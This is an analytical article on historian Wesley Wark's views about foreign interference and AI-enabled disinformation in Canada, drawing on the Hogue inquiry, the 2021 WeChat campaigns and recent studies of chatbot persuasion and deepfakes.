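# Wesley Wark on AI-enabled disinformation and foreign interference in Canadian democracy

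## Wark, and how foreign interference became a Canadian controversy (to 2023)

Wesley Wark is a Canadian historian of intelligence who comments on national security for newspapers, parliamentary committees and courts. Since 2022, much of his commentary has concerned foreign interference, meaning covert, deceptive or threatening attempts by other states to shape Canadian politics, online or in person. He takes the threat seriously but doubts that foreign disinformation often changes how people think. His work on the subject covers the Freedom Convoy protests of 2022, the leaks about China that led to a public inquiry, and a 2026 court case over a proposed referendum on Alberta's independence. In this work, AI is one of several tools that a foreign state might use.

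Wark taught at the University of Toronto from 1988 to 2013, including courses on the history of intelligence. He is a former editor of the journal *Intelligence and National Security* and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. He also writes a newsletter on national security. In the affidavit he filed in the Alberta case in January 2026, he says he wrote a classified history of the Canadian intelligence community for the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. He sat on the Prime Minister's Advisory Council on National Security from 2005 to 2009 and has at times held a top-secret clearance. According to the Balsillie School's profile *Wesley Wark*, he also advised the minister of public safety between 2015 and 2019. He has testified in court as an expert witness, including at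 the sentencing of Jeffrey Delisle, a naval officer who spied for Russia.

That record gives him credibility on how agencies collect intelligence and how ministers mishandle it, but less on what happens on social media, where he relies mostly on data that other people gathered.

### What the terms mean

Canadian law has described foreign interference since 1984, when Parliament created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The CSIS Act counts among the threats to Canada's security "foreign influenced activities" that are detrimental to the country's interests and are also clandestine or deceptive, or involve a threat to any person. An activity has to do harm, then, and do it in one of those ways. An embassy that lobbies openly against a Canadian tariff may well damage Canadian interests, but this is foreign influence, which governments normally treat as lawful diplomacy. If the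 embassy secretly pays a community group to attack a candidate, that is interference. (The Act's own wording is confusing here, since it says "influenced" where people now say "interference".)

In the *Final Report* of the public inquiry into foreign interference, Hogue (2025) agreed with a committee of parliamentarians that interference can be hard to tell apart from ordinary politics or diplomacy, and thought that this would probably always be so. She noted that some intelligence officials hesitated to call an activity interference for fear of wrongly labelling it a threat.

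*Foreign Interference Online* (Wark, 2024) borrows three definitions of false and misleading information from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal agency. Misinformation is false but not meant to cause harm. Disinformation is deliberately false and meant to manipulate or do damage. Malinformation exaggerates something true in a way that misleads and may cause harm. The same invented claim about a party's platform can therefore be disinformation when a consulate's staff write it and misinformation when a voter who believes it sends it to a cousin. Telling the two apart requires knowing the person's intent, which a screenshot rarely shows.

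Wark departs from these definitions in the 2026 affidavit, where he uses "malinformation" to mean the amplification of misinformation, leaving out the element of truth. The Cyber Centre's definition is better because it identifies material that a fact-checker cannot simply mark as false.

### Who watches, and who may warn the public

No single federal body handles interference from the first sign to the public warning. The work begins with CSIS, which investigates threats in Canada and abroad and advises the government on them. CSIS officers cannot arrest anyone, and the CSIS Act excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent from their mandate unless these accompany one of the threats it lists. But they may use what the law calls threat reduction measures to disrupt a person or group engaged in interference, even in politics. Wark raised a concern about this power in testimony recorded in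 the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2023). He told MPs that publicly naming a suspected agent might work but needed safeguards against abuse, and he reminded them of E. Herbert Norman, the Canadian diplomat who killed himself after a McCarthy-era campaign falsely accused him of being a Communist agent.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. Its statute forbids it from directing those activities at Canadians or anyone in Canada. It may give technical help to CSIS or the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but only within the legal powers of the agency it is helping.

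Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, has a unit called the Rapid Response Mechanism that monitors foreign disinformation online. The unit grew out of an agreement among the G7 countries at their June 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, to share information and coordinate responses to threats against their democracies. It can analyse a campaign and publish its findings, but it cannot order a platform to take anything down. In August 2023 its analysts detected an information operation against the Conservative MP Michael Chong and judged it "highly probable" that China was behind it.

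The government announced the remaining two bodies in January 2019, ahead of that year's election. The SITE (Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections) Task Force brings together staff from CSIS, CSE, the RCMP and Global Affairs. During a campaign, they pool and assess what their agencies know, then pass it to a panel of five senior civil servants: the clerk of the Privy Council, the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser, and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. The panel may tell the public only if it concludes that one or more incidents threaten the integrity of a federal election. Its protocol does not cover provincial votes or the months between federal campaigns. In 2021, the panel judged that any interference had fallen short of the threshold for telling the public.

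The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, reviewed the system in 2024. It found that the task force and the panel were ready for broad, mostly online interference of the kind Russia attempted in the United States in 2016. They were poorly placed to deal with person-to-person interference in a single riding (a parliamentary constituency), which the agency considered the more significant threat to Canadian democracy. Hogue generally agreed with its conclusions.

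### The Freedom Convoy paper

Wark's first substantial contribution to this debate was about the Freedom Convoy, a protest against COVID-19 vaccine mandates that no foreign state is known to have organised. In January and February 2022 the convoy occupied the centre of Ottawa while allied groups blocked border crossings. The federal government cleared the streets by invoking the Emergencies Act for the first time. In the Hill Times article *Invoking Emergencies Act necessary step to tackle protests amid jurisdictional 'squabbling'*, Wark said that invoking the Act was the right call and that the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had waited too long.

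The Act requires an inquiry after any such use. Justice Paul Rouleau led this one, the Public Order Emergency Commission, which published seventeen commissioned research papers. One was Wark's *The Role of Intelligence in Public Order Emergencies* (October 2022). Wark also spoke at the commission's hearing on 30 November 2022, on a panel with two former CSIS directors, Ward Elcock and Richard Fadden.

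For its discussion of social media, the paper drew on an investigation by The Verge, an American technology news site. Its reporters found that by the time the trucks had converged on Ottawa, five administrators with ties to the United States were running the convoy's Facebook activity. According to The Verge, a small group of local conspiracy theorists had started it, and the American right then gave them "a megaphone". Wark also noted content mills in Bangladesh and Bulgaria, and an account stolen from a woman in Missouri.

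*U.S. accounts drive Canadian convoy protest chatter* (Axios, 2022) also supports the point about amplification. It published data from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, showing that known US sources of misleading information drove most of the Facebook and Twitter posts about the protest. Amplification by foreigners does not amount to interference by a foreign state, however. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London investigated one of the Bulgarian groups and thought its operator was probably motivated by money. The National Observer (2022) reported testimony from David Vigneault, then the director of CSIS, that none of the threats defined in the CSIS Act, including foreign influence, had materialised in the protests. The convoy's original GoFundMe appeal raised more than $10 million, mainly from donors in Canada.

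Federal officials told Rouleau that they had no basis to believe a foreign disinformation campaign had produced the convoy. He accepted their evidence but thought it might oversimplify, because foreign states had already spread so much disinformation about COVID-19 before the convoy began. He called social media an "accelerant" for false information and said that nobody could measure its overall effect precisely. His assessment seems about right, and it means that Wark uses the term "interference" too loosely when his 2026 affidavit begins the modern history of interference in Canada with the convoy. The convoy is a good example of a Canadian grievance with a loud American audience and no proof that any government was directing it. Wark met the same combination again in Alberta.

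The paper's main subject was what the agencies knew. Wark described a protest whose makeup kept shifting, and he treated the acknowledged lack of a "full intelligence picture" as a significant admission. Some of the important information was public. ISD's researchers traced the Bulgarian group through the details Facebook displays about who runs a page, which takes no warrant or informant. Collecting and analyzing such public material is known as open-source intelligence. Wark has since advised the Privy Council Office on strengthening its open-source work, and he returns to the same gap in his later writing. In 2023, he presented MPs with a second lesson from the inquiry. Jody Thomas, the national security and intelligence adviser, had testified that she struggled to pull together a government response without a national security strategy. Canada had last published one in 2004.

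### From the leaks to the inquiry

Officials had warned about foreign interference for years but drew little attention. CSE published a report on cyber threats to elections in 2017, and CSIS raised hostile states' targeting of democratic institutions in its public report for 2018. In 2019 the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members hold top-secret clearances, observed that Canadian journalists and academics gave foreign interference minimal coverage. CSIS did not devote a public report to the subject until July 2021, and that report named no countries and gave no case studies.

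That changed in the autumn of 2022, when Global News and *The Globe and Mail* began running stories based on leaks about alleged Chinese interference, first in the 2019 federal election and then in the 2021 election. The reporters relied on anonymous officials and on classified documents that they saw but never published, so readers could not check the context. On 17 February 2023 the *Globe* reported that CSIS documents revealed a Chinese strategy to return Trudeau's Liberals with only a minority in 2021 and to defeat Conservatives whom Beijing considered unfriendly, partly through a disputed campaign aimed at Chinese-Canadian voters. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, accused the government of a cover-up.

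On 6 March Trudeau asked the parliamentarians' committee and the review agency to investigate. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) lists other measures from the same announcement, including a national coordinator against foreign interference and $5.5 million for civil society groups that counter disinformation. On 15 March the government appointed David Johnston, a former governor general, as independent special rapporteur. In his *First Report*, Johnston described his job as finding out whether foreign governments were trying to influence candidates or voters, whether Ottawa had failed to act on intelligence about it, and whether the country needed a further public process.

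Johnston reported on 23 May. He found that foreign governments, China above all, were constantly trying to influence candidates and voters, but saw no reason to doubt the results of either election. He thought that reporters had misread some of the leaked intelligence. He recommended public hearings under his own direction instead of a public inquiry, which made his position politically untenable. In *Missing the point on growing foreign interference*, Wark wrote that the furious reaction revealed more about the frayed state of Canadian politics than about Johnston's 56-page report, and linked it to the mistrust that COVID-19 and the convoy had brought out.

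A week after the report, Wark defended the idea of hearings before the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs. He said judicial inquiries are slow; he had taken part in three and guessed that they typically took two to three years. Much of the evidence would also have to stay secret, since some of the leaked material plainly came from intercepted communications among Chinese officials. He thought Canada most lacked public understanding of national security, and that open hearings would improve it more than a court-like process would. He also noted, in a point the press coverage had largely missed, that although an intercepted message may show what a consulate intends, intelligence officers must also establish whether it has the capability and opportunity to carry out the plan.

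Thomas Juneau, a University of Ottawa professor who testified beside him, agreed that an inquiry would add little but was unconvinced by the argument from secrecy, because a judge could hear sensitive evidence in private and publish conclusions. Margaret McCuaig-Johnston, a former senior civil servant who appeared next, argued that an inquiry could report publicly because Johnston had already done so, going through a dozen leaked allegations and giving his findings on each.

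The House of Commons voted the next day, 31 May, to call on Johnston to step aside. He resigned on 9 June, blaming the partisan atmosphere around his work. After a summer of negotiation, the government created a public inquiry on 7 September 2023. All four recognised parties agreed on its terms and on its commissioner, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue of the Quebec Court of Appeal. Her mandate covered the 2019 and 2021 federal elections and Ottawa's capacity to respond to interference, but not referendums. Hogue produced an initial report within eight months and a final one in under seventeen, faster than Wark had expected. In his 2026 affidavit, he called the inquiry, which he had once advised against, "a major milestone".

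## How disinformation works, and what AI adds: Wark's argument in 2024

In January 2024, four months after the government created the Hogue inquiry, Wark published *Foreign Interference Online*, a policy brief for a CIGI project on freedom of thought. He took his definition of that freedom from Susie Alegre, who co-led the project. She divides freedom of thought into the ability to keep thoughts private, freedom from manipulation, and protection against punishment for thoughts alone. Wark argued that a foreign state is unlikely to get at Canadians' private thoughts or punish them for thinking, so its disinformation mainly threatens their freedom from manipulation.

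### Why most disinformation is noise

The brief starts with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the regime controls people by destroying information, dropping inconvenient records down "memory holes". A foreign state cannot do this to a democracy, so it adds information instead. It amplifies the channels it favours and tries to crowd out the truth with false and harmful material. Wark called the most intense campaigns "cognitive warfare". But this material has to compete with everything else people read and hear, and he thought foreign states were often bad at this.

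Writing a rumour that voters in Vancouver will believe requires knowing what they read and worry about. Wark suggested a rough ranking in which local collaborators know most, diplomats posted to the country know less, and intelligence officers working from abroad know least. The officials who design a campaign may therefore understand the target country poorly. They also have their own careers to consider. Wark cited *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, a 2019 report by Christina Nemr and William Gangware, which concluded that Chinese journalists abroad worked more to impress their superiors than to persuade foreigners.

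Even a competent campaign may have no detectable effect. Nemr and Gangware described the posts that Russia pushed during the 2016 American election as a tiny amount compared with everything else on Twitter and Facebook. Wark had urged MPs to be cautious in 2023, and he applied the same caution to the leaked instructions for Chinese diplomats and their proxies to attack the Conservatives in 2021, because nobody knew whether the message had reached voters or changed any minds.

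This led him to a "working hypothesis, perhaps provocative", that such campaigns are "rarely able to actually change societal thinking". They can still pollute public debate with noise and harden beliefs that people already hold, which makes it harder to think freely. The hypothesis is plausible, but it is about whole societies. A campaign that fails to change societal thinking could still change the result in a riding, which a few hundred voters can decide.

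His explanation of why some falsehoods do spread is weaker. He wrote that they go viral when they play on fear and when readers think many others have seen them, an impression that bots can fake. He based this herd effect on a 2008 study of consensus in human crowds by John Dyer and colleagues, which offers little support for a claim about social media.

Wark was wary of the usual remedies. A government that floods the internet with facts, warns people about a story in advance or debunks it afterwards is also trying to shape what they think, and it cannot reliably measure whether it succeeded. He saw more promise in published threat assessments that educate the public, police and intelligence operations to disrupt campaigns, warnings and laws that protect elections, and close work with the communities that foreign states target.

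Wark made three recommendations, none of which covered disruption or election law. He said the security agencies should lead in improving public understanding of threats, including disinformation. He wanted that understanding to be balanced, covering the inherent weaknesses of disinformation campaigns as well as the openings a democracy gives them. Because diaspora communities face the greatest danger, he said, governments should offer them sensitive outreach and pay for local projects that help them resist.

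Wark barely discussed AI in the brief. He mentioned deepfakes and synthetic imagery once, and called it "an open question" whether technology would on balance reduce or increase people's vulnerability.

### The "tidal wave"

By June he sounded much more worried. In *What Is Foreign Interference, Beyond the Headlines?* (2024), Wark warned that a "tidal wave" of AI-made falsehood might be coming, from both chatbots and deepfakes. Chatbots could produce polarizing political stories on a huge scale and with "the feel of genuine debate", so one operator could write both sides of an argument and pose as supporters of each. Deepfakes, by contrast, fabricate evidence that something happened. Wark's example was a video that appeared to show the head of Ukrainian intelligence claiming responsibility for the terrorist attack on Crocus City Hall, near Moscow. The fake was striking, but it reached its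 audience through a Russian television channel.

Wark feared that the Hogue inquiry would miss all this. It had asked politicians, campaign workers and members of diaspora communities to write in about their experiences of interference by 31 July. That might bring out accounts of intimidation, but people seldom know when a foreign state has fed them a false story. Wark also complained that Hogue's first report described an impact on the "election ecosystem" without explaining how foreign states had caused it. He co-wrote a CIGI submission to the inquiry.

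Wark wrote that the answer "can only be found in public education", though in January he had listed education as one measure among several. He quoted Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who created the deepfake-detection site TrueMedia.org, as saying that whatever detection tools can do, people "still need to decide if it is real". Wark wanted the inquiry to provide some of this education.

The January brief and the June article are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. In June, Wark still thought that disinformation works by reinforcing what people are already inclined to believe. If he is right, AI mostly makes noise easier to produce, and the January hypothesis can still hold. But that does not explain why he now called digital disinformation "potentially more deadly" than traditional interference. For that, AI would have to make falsehoods more persuasive or carry them to more people,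 and he didn't show that it does either. His January remarks about herds could have supported the claim, since chatbots can imitate a crowd, but he did not make the connection. He had also asked for a balanced view of disinformation's strengths and weaknesses, but the June article deals almost entirely with its strengths. In early 2025 he went further, writing in *Canadian democracy and foreign interference*, published in the journal *The Round Table*, that AI and deepfakes had "dramatically boosted" the capacity to interfere.

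### O'Toole and Chiu on WeChat

Both texts draw on the 2021 federal election, held more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Hogue reconstructed the events in the Public Inquiry into Foreign Interference's *Initial Report* (2024). In late August the Rapid Response Mechanism noticed users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat claiming that Conservative leader Erin O'Toole would ban the app if he won. On 28 August York BBS, a popular WeChat news account with possible links to China, shared an anonymous post that repeated the claim and called O'Toole the "Canadian version of Trump".

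The next story began on 8 September, when *The Hill Times*, a Canadian newspaper, quoted a political analyst as saying that the Conservatives almost wanted to break off diplomatic relations with China. A day later the *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet, used the article in its own piece. Within a week at least eight popular WeChat news accounts in Canada had shared the story, and more than a dozen Chinese state and provincial outlets had published it.

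Kenny Chiu, the Conservative MP for Steveston–Richmond East, near Vancouver, was attacked more personally. In April he had introduced a bill to create a registry of foreign agents, which named no country. On 6 September 105.9 Yes My Radio, an outlet in Markham, Ontario, published an anonymous Chinese-language blog post warning that anyone with ties to China might have to register. Another Markham site attributed his "anti-China" stance to his Hong Kong background, and a Toronto-area newspaper ran an anonymous article accusing him of trying to suppress Chinese Canadians. According to Canadian intelligence files, both Markham outlets have close ties to the Chinese government or its media. Chiu tried to answer, but Chinese-language outlets did not carry his reply, and Chinese volunteers stopped coming forward. He reported the matter to CSIS, which asked for printed copies of his screenshots.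 He lost his seat, and CSIS told him nothing more until 2023.

The agencies saw much of this as it happened. According to the Foreign Interference Commission's *2021 Election Period*, a government timeline, the SITE Task Force told the public warning panel about the WeChat ban story on 31 August. CTV News' *China may have tried to discourage Canadians from voting Conservative* reported that the Rapid Response Mechanism wrote about a possible Chinese Communist Party operation on 13 September, a week before the vote. Its analysts saw signs of coordination but had no evidence that a state was directing it.

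Attribution was difficult partly because the stories grew out of a real bill before Parliament and a real quotation in an Ottawa newspaper. Much of the material was also anonymous. A Chinese-language outlet in Canada might repeat Beijing's line because an official told it to, because it had a partnership with Chinese state media or because its editor agreed, and the post would look the same in each case. In a memo quoted by the Western Standard, officials noted that WeChat's owner, Tencent, does not tell the public when it discovers suspected interference.

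The panel felt unable to act without attribution, because it regarded falsehoods in an election debate as protected expression unless a foreign state sponsored or amplified them. It also thought Chiu's own public statements had "cleansed" the information ecosystem. Hogue found the decision reasonable, but the second argument worried her because a false story can do damage before it fades.

After the election, the Conservatives named thirteen ridings where they suspected interference. SITE replied in October that it could not "decisively conclude" that China had secretly tried to influence the results in all of them. In a February 2023 briefing note, CSIS went further, saying that the timing, similar wording and partnership agreements all suggested that China had orchestrated or directed the online efforts. The CSIS director told Hogue that this did not change SITE's conclusion. Wark, writing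 a month after Hogue published this evidence, reported only that the agencies could not detect covert direction by the Chinese state. This oversimplifies their findings, because they had found signs of covert direction but could not prove who was behind it.

Nobody can say how many votes the stories changed. O'Toole testified that his party believes it lost up to nine seats because of Chinese interference, according to The Bureau's *Ottawa knew of Chinese Communist attacks on Conservatives in 2021*. Hogue found that interference had not changed which party governed, but that it might have affected the result in a small number of ridings. The campaign against Chiu, whoever ran it, depended on outlets his constituents already read, so a chatbot could have written the posts faster but could not have provided that audience.

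### What chatbots can do to a voter

Wark wrote his warnings before researchers tested chatbots on Canadian voters. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran their experiment in the week before the April 2025 federal election. The 1,530 people who completed it rated their preference between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre on a 100-point scale, chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and then discussed that issue with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot to argue for one of the two men and instructed about half the chatbots not to use facts or evidence.

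AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that chatbots promoting a candidate moved people who opposed that candidate by about 10 points, compared with at most 3.9 points in a similar American experiment in 2024. Conversations with a pro-Carney bot raised the share of participants intending to vote for him by about 5 percentage points. The pro-Poilievre bots gained 7 points when they could use facts and only 2.5 when they could not.

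These results challenge Wark's view that disinformation only reinforces what people are inclined to believe, because the bots changed the minds of opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same on British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had prepared in advance and stood to win cash prizes. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. People seemed to be persuaded by the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and they were largely unable to tell which were false.

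An earlier experiment with 5,267 people had a more reassuring result. A chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, according to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). Both findings may be right, because Hackenburg and colleagues used mostly newer models and compared them with people typing.

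The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and those in the Canadian study knew they were talking to an AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A covert foreign operator would have to find the right voters, get past a platform's checks on fake accounts and keep them typing for about that long, while they also heard opposing views from friends, news reports and rival campaigns. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later. That would matter less to an operator who reached people in the last week of a campaign.

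The experiments also differed from the situation Wark described, because they tested private conversations with one willing person and he was worried about false crowds in public debate. Operators have begun trying to use AI in public debate too. Underreported China's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* describes how accounts later banned by OpenAI used ChatGPT to create fake news pages and fake American veterans. This shows that the tactic exists, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

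### Whether deepfakes matter

Recorded cases of AI in election interference have risen steeply. According to Amandé and Yllescas in *Safeguarding Canadian Democracy*, the Communications Security Establishment counted 102 across 41 elections worldwide in 2023 and 2024, up from one in the period before. That is still only two or three cases per election on average.

Politically harmful deepfakes drew few views around the 2025 Canadian election. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025. It flagged 5.9% of them as deepfakes, which the researchers define as any AI-generated images. About half were harmless or unrelated to politics, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic images that could pass for news were rarer but attracted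 more views than most other political fakes. The detector missed about a fifth of the fakes in a validation test.

The bigger limitation is that the study covered neither video nor WeChat. DFRLab's *China-linked WeChat accounts spread disinformation in advance of 2021 Canadian election* (2021) had already suggested that Chinese propaganda might spread further on Chinese-language apps than on Twitter. The study therefore provides little evidence about the diaspora readers who concerned Wark most.

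Laboratory studies suggest that deepfakes persuade about as well as older kinds of media. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 people in 2020, which found little evidence that deepfakes had a unique power to fool voters. The fakes have since improved. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), only 16.4% of participants correctly identified a deepfake after watching one, yet deepfakes moved opinion about as much as authentic video. An Irish experiment had mixed results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* reports that 25% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after seeing a high-quality deepfake, compared with 6% of those who had only read about it. But the fakes targeting one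 of the two politicians, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

According to the literature review in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), deepfakes are more likely to erode confidence in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a particular candidate. Such a loss of trust is close to the pollution Wark described in January.

Public education may help less than Wark hoped. In the Utah Valley University study, participants who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes were no better at telling whether they had seen one than those who said they were not at all familiar. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported research in which deepfakes damaged politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. Familiarity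 isn't the same as training, and neither study tested the sustained public education Wark wanted. Still, his January list, which also included disrupting operations and warning voters during elections, looks better on this evidence than the single answer he gave in June.

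## The Hogue report, the Trump administration and the 2025 election

Justice Hogue published her final report on 28 January 2025, after hearing more than 150 witnesses, and her findings were mostly reassuring. In *Final Report, Volume 1* (2025), she stood by her earlier conclusion that foreign interference had not decided who governed, though it might have affected the results in a few ridings. She knew of no federal law or policy that had changed because of it. In *Final Report, Volume 3* (2025), she ranked China as the country most active in interfering, followed by India. Russia had the means to interfere but seemed to have little interest in doing so in Canada.

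In June 2024, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians caused alarm by reporting intelligence that some parliamentarians were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference. Hogue responded to that alarm in her report, finding some troubling conduct but no evidence of "traitors" conspiring with foreign states.

One case shows why she was cautious. In July 2024 the government gave her a list of suspected instances of interference. In one, a foreign official had allegedly coerced an MP into taking a particular action in Parliament. In September CSIS checked the public record and found that the MP had never taken that action. The agency had considered its sources reliable, and it had not checked earlier because the MP was not under investigation. The government removed the case from the list. Wark had long complained that Canada neglected open-source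 intelligence, and this case illustrates the problem better than any example he gave.

Hogue used much stronger language about disinformation. She called information manipulation, "whether foreign or not", the biggest single risk to Canadian democracy and "an existential threat". That is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same volume that foreign states' efforts to stir up division "have not been too successful yet". Her two Canadian examples were the 2021 campaign against O'Toole and another that followed Trudeau's announcement of suspected Indian involvement in the killing of Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Sikh separatist in British Columbia. She could not establish a definite link to a foreign state in either case. DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025) describes the overall effect as a gradual loss of public confidence, which could reconcile her two positions because confidence can fall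 even while elections remain sound. But such a loss would be hard to attribute to disinformation alone, because Hogue thought official secrecy had also damaged trust.

Hogue wrote little about AI. She said generative AI and deepfakes "represent a significant change since the past two general elections" because they make false content easier and faster to produce and spread. In her opinion, they also make it more effective. Her main example was Xin Liu, a well-known critic of the Chinese Communist Party. A network of automated accounts circulated three YouTube videos, believed to be deepfakes, in which he appeared to vilify the Canadian prime minister. Analysts at the Rapid Response Mechanism thought the effect on Liu was probably very large, since he may have received hundreds of thousands of alerts falsely claiming that he had libelled parliamentarians. They also thought deepfakes could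 make such campaigns more persuasive, but the harm they described was to Liu. The case is good evidence that AI helps with harassment, but only weak evidence that it changes votes.

### Do the definitions "lock"?

Wark responded a few days later with *Social media, disinfo and foreign interference in the era of Trump*, published in The Line, a Canadian online magazine. He took two lessons from the inquiry. The first was that secrecy about threats is itself damaging. Applying this to relations with Donald Trump's new administration, he argued that the Canadian government should explain clearly how the two countries cooperate on defence, intelligence and the border. Otherwise, he warned, Canada might fall prey to "a tsunami of misleading U.S. claims".

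Wark's second lesson was to focus on disinformation, and he called Hogue's attention to it one of the report's greatest strengths. Hogue had written that disinformation can change how a society thinks. A year earlier, Wark had hypothesized that foreign campaigns rarely do, but he did not mention that hypothesis here. Perhaps he thought AI or Trump had made such a change more likely, but he needed to say so.

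Wark connected disinformation with foreign interference by arguing that their definitions "lock." He compared the Cyber Centre's definition of disinformation with Hogue's definition of interference, which follows the CSIS Act in requiring secrecy, deception or a threat.

Disinformation and foreign interference overlap when a state secretly runs a network of fake accounts. But disinformation can also come from a swindler who invents a story about a politician to sell cryptocurrency, with no state involved. A state can also interfere without publishing falsehoods, for instance by secretly paying for a candidate's campaign.

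Open statements, such as a president's false claim about Canada at a press conference, are a harder case because everyone knows who made them. Hogue's definition might still cover such a claim because it includes deceptive activity. But when she distinguished interference from legitimate influence, she wrote that interference is "covert or threatening" and did not mention deception. On that account, an open falsehood would count as influence unless it came with a threat. The definitions therefore overlap only partly, and much of what worried Wark about Trump falls where they differ.

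### The United States as a source

Wark observed that Hogue never mentioned the United States as a source of disinformation. He did not blame her, since the idea would have seemed "wild-eyed" when the inquiry began and Trump won his second term near its end. In The Round Table, Wark warned that Trump's early actions had since raised concerns that the United States might join the countries interfering in Canada.

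He did not describe a covert American operation in either article. The tariff threats and talk of annexation were public, and he gave no examples of the "high-volume, anti-Canadian information operations" he referred to. Researchers have since voiced similar fears. In Global News' *As AI 'very quickly' blurs truth and fiction* (2026), Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina said Canadians were certain to see deepfakes from the Trump administration and its proxies, and had already seen some. In January 2026, critics accused the White House of using AI to make a Minnesota protester appear to be crying in a photograph, and a White House official replied that "the memes will continue".

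This suggests that the administration is willing to publish fakes under its own name, which is reason enough to monitor it, but it doesn't show that the administration is running a secret campaign against Canada. Marcus Kolga, who founded the monitoring project DisinfoWatch, was also most worried about a future possibility, that Trump might order the government to start spreading disinformation about Canadian unity. In February 2026 Nathalie Drouin, the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser, told MPs that Canada expected the United States, like every other country, to stay out of its domestic politics. She was answering the only question on the subject in a two-hour hearing.

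### Wark's verdict on the remedies

Of Hogue's 51 recommendations, Wark thought the eleventh was the most useful for dealing with Trump. He described it as urging the government to create an open-source intelligence unit to monitor disinformation, though Hogue only asked the government to "consider" creating one. Wark said the unit could examine American interference and the behaviour of platforms such as Elon Musk's X, and that its findings could support public warnings, diplomatic protests and "selective counter-narratives". He had been more wary of counter-narratives in 2024.

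The Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report, Volume 5* gives the reasons for the proposal. The Rapid Response Mechanism does this work during federal elections, but the foreign ministry's mandate does not include routine monitoring at home, and the task takes staff away from international affairs. No other federal body had that mandate, although disinformation campaigns continue between elections. Canada also lacked a clear legal framework for collecting domestic material of this kind, so Hogue's tenth recommendation called for one that protected privacy. She stressed that she did not want the government to monitor all social media or anyone's private messages.

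Wark left the tenth recommendation out of his article, though the unit he wanted depends on it. McQuinn's research suggests that ordinary Canadians spread 83% of disinformation without realising it is false. A unit looking for foreign campaigns would therefore spend much of its time reading posts by Canadians who are entitled to be wrong. Even so, Wark was right to put this remedy first, because without regular monitoring analysts cannot tell whether a sudden burst of posts during an election campaign is unusual.

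Hogue also suggested that the government consider requiring news and social media outlets to label altered content, and helping universities or civil society groups build a public tool for checking whether content is fake. She listed both ideas under digital and media literacy, in keeping with her view that every Canadian needs tools to navigate a complicated information environment. Wark mocked the second as "a disinformation magic wand!" and saw little depth or "likely traction" in such proposals.

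The evidence on labels mostly supports him. According to Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026), Pascal Schneiders reviewed research showing that people notice labels selectively and that the effect can wear off. Labels can also lead readers to assume that unlabelled material is true. This is a serious problem when the most dangerous material comes from covert operators, who have no reason to label their work. An AI label also indicates how an image was made, not whether its message is true.

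Many lawmakers still want AI content labelled. Narcity's *AI content should be labelled* reports that a House of Commons committee called for standard, visible labels across digital platforms and broadcasters. The European Union's AI Act already contains duties to tell people when they encounter certain AI-made or AI-altered content, and the European Commission (2026) has published a study on marking such material that discusses combining several methods. David Morrison, Canada's deputy foreign minister, was less keen, telling MPs in February 2026 that he did not know whether there was support for labels and that it was hard to make the government the judge of what is true.

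A verification tool would face a different problem. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), an international non-profit, argued that detecting fakes remains slower and more costly than making them, and that no single measure will be enough. Even the detector that Livernoche and colleagues used missed some fakes, and a voter would trust a fake more after a tool had cleared it. Labels and detectors would have done little about the WeChat stories of 2021, which relied on slanted text rather than faked images.

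Wark's dismissal was too broad because he passed over more specific proposals in the same report. Hogue wanted the election law's ban on impersonation to cover manipulating a person's voice or image, except in parody and satire. She also endorsed the chief electoral officer's request for a clear marker on AI-made election messages. The expanded impersonation ban would let investigators pursue people who make deepfakes, at least those living in Canada, and would not depend on voters noticing anything.

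In The Round Table, Wark drew lessons for other Commonwealth countries, which he said needed to understand trends in interference, gather intelligence on it, monitor foreign disinformation and warn the public about it. He also recommended open government, public mechanisms to protect elections and strong independent review bodies. Above all, he wanted a resilient society, with media and education that help people recognise disinformation campaigns. This programme is broader than the reliance on public education he had favoured in June 2024, but it doesn't specify which measures a small country should fund first.

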